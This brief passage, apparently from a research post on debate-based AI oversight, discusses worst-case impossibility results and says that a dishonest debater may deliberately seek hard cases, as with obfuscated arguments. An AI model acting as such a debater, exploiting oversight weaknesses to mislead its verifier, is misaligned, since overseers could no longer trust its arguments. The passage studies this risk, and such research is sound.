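A worst-case impossibility result also shows only that no method works on every input. Route-planning software can do well on real maps even if it would fail on some artificial map, because nobody is trying to make it fail. AISI therefore asks for problems that correspond to tasks people want AI systems to do and for which a prover and verifier provably can't guarantee safety.

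Hard cases may be more common in oversight than on maps because a dishonest debater has a reason to look for them, as the obfuscated arguments about physics showed.
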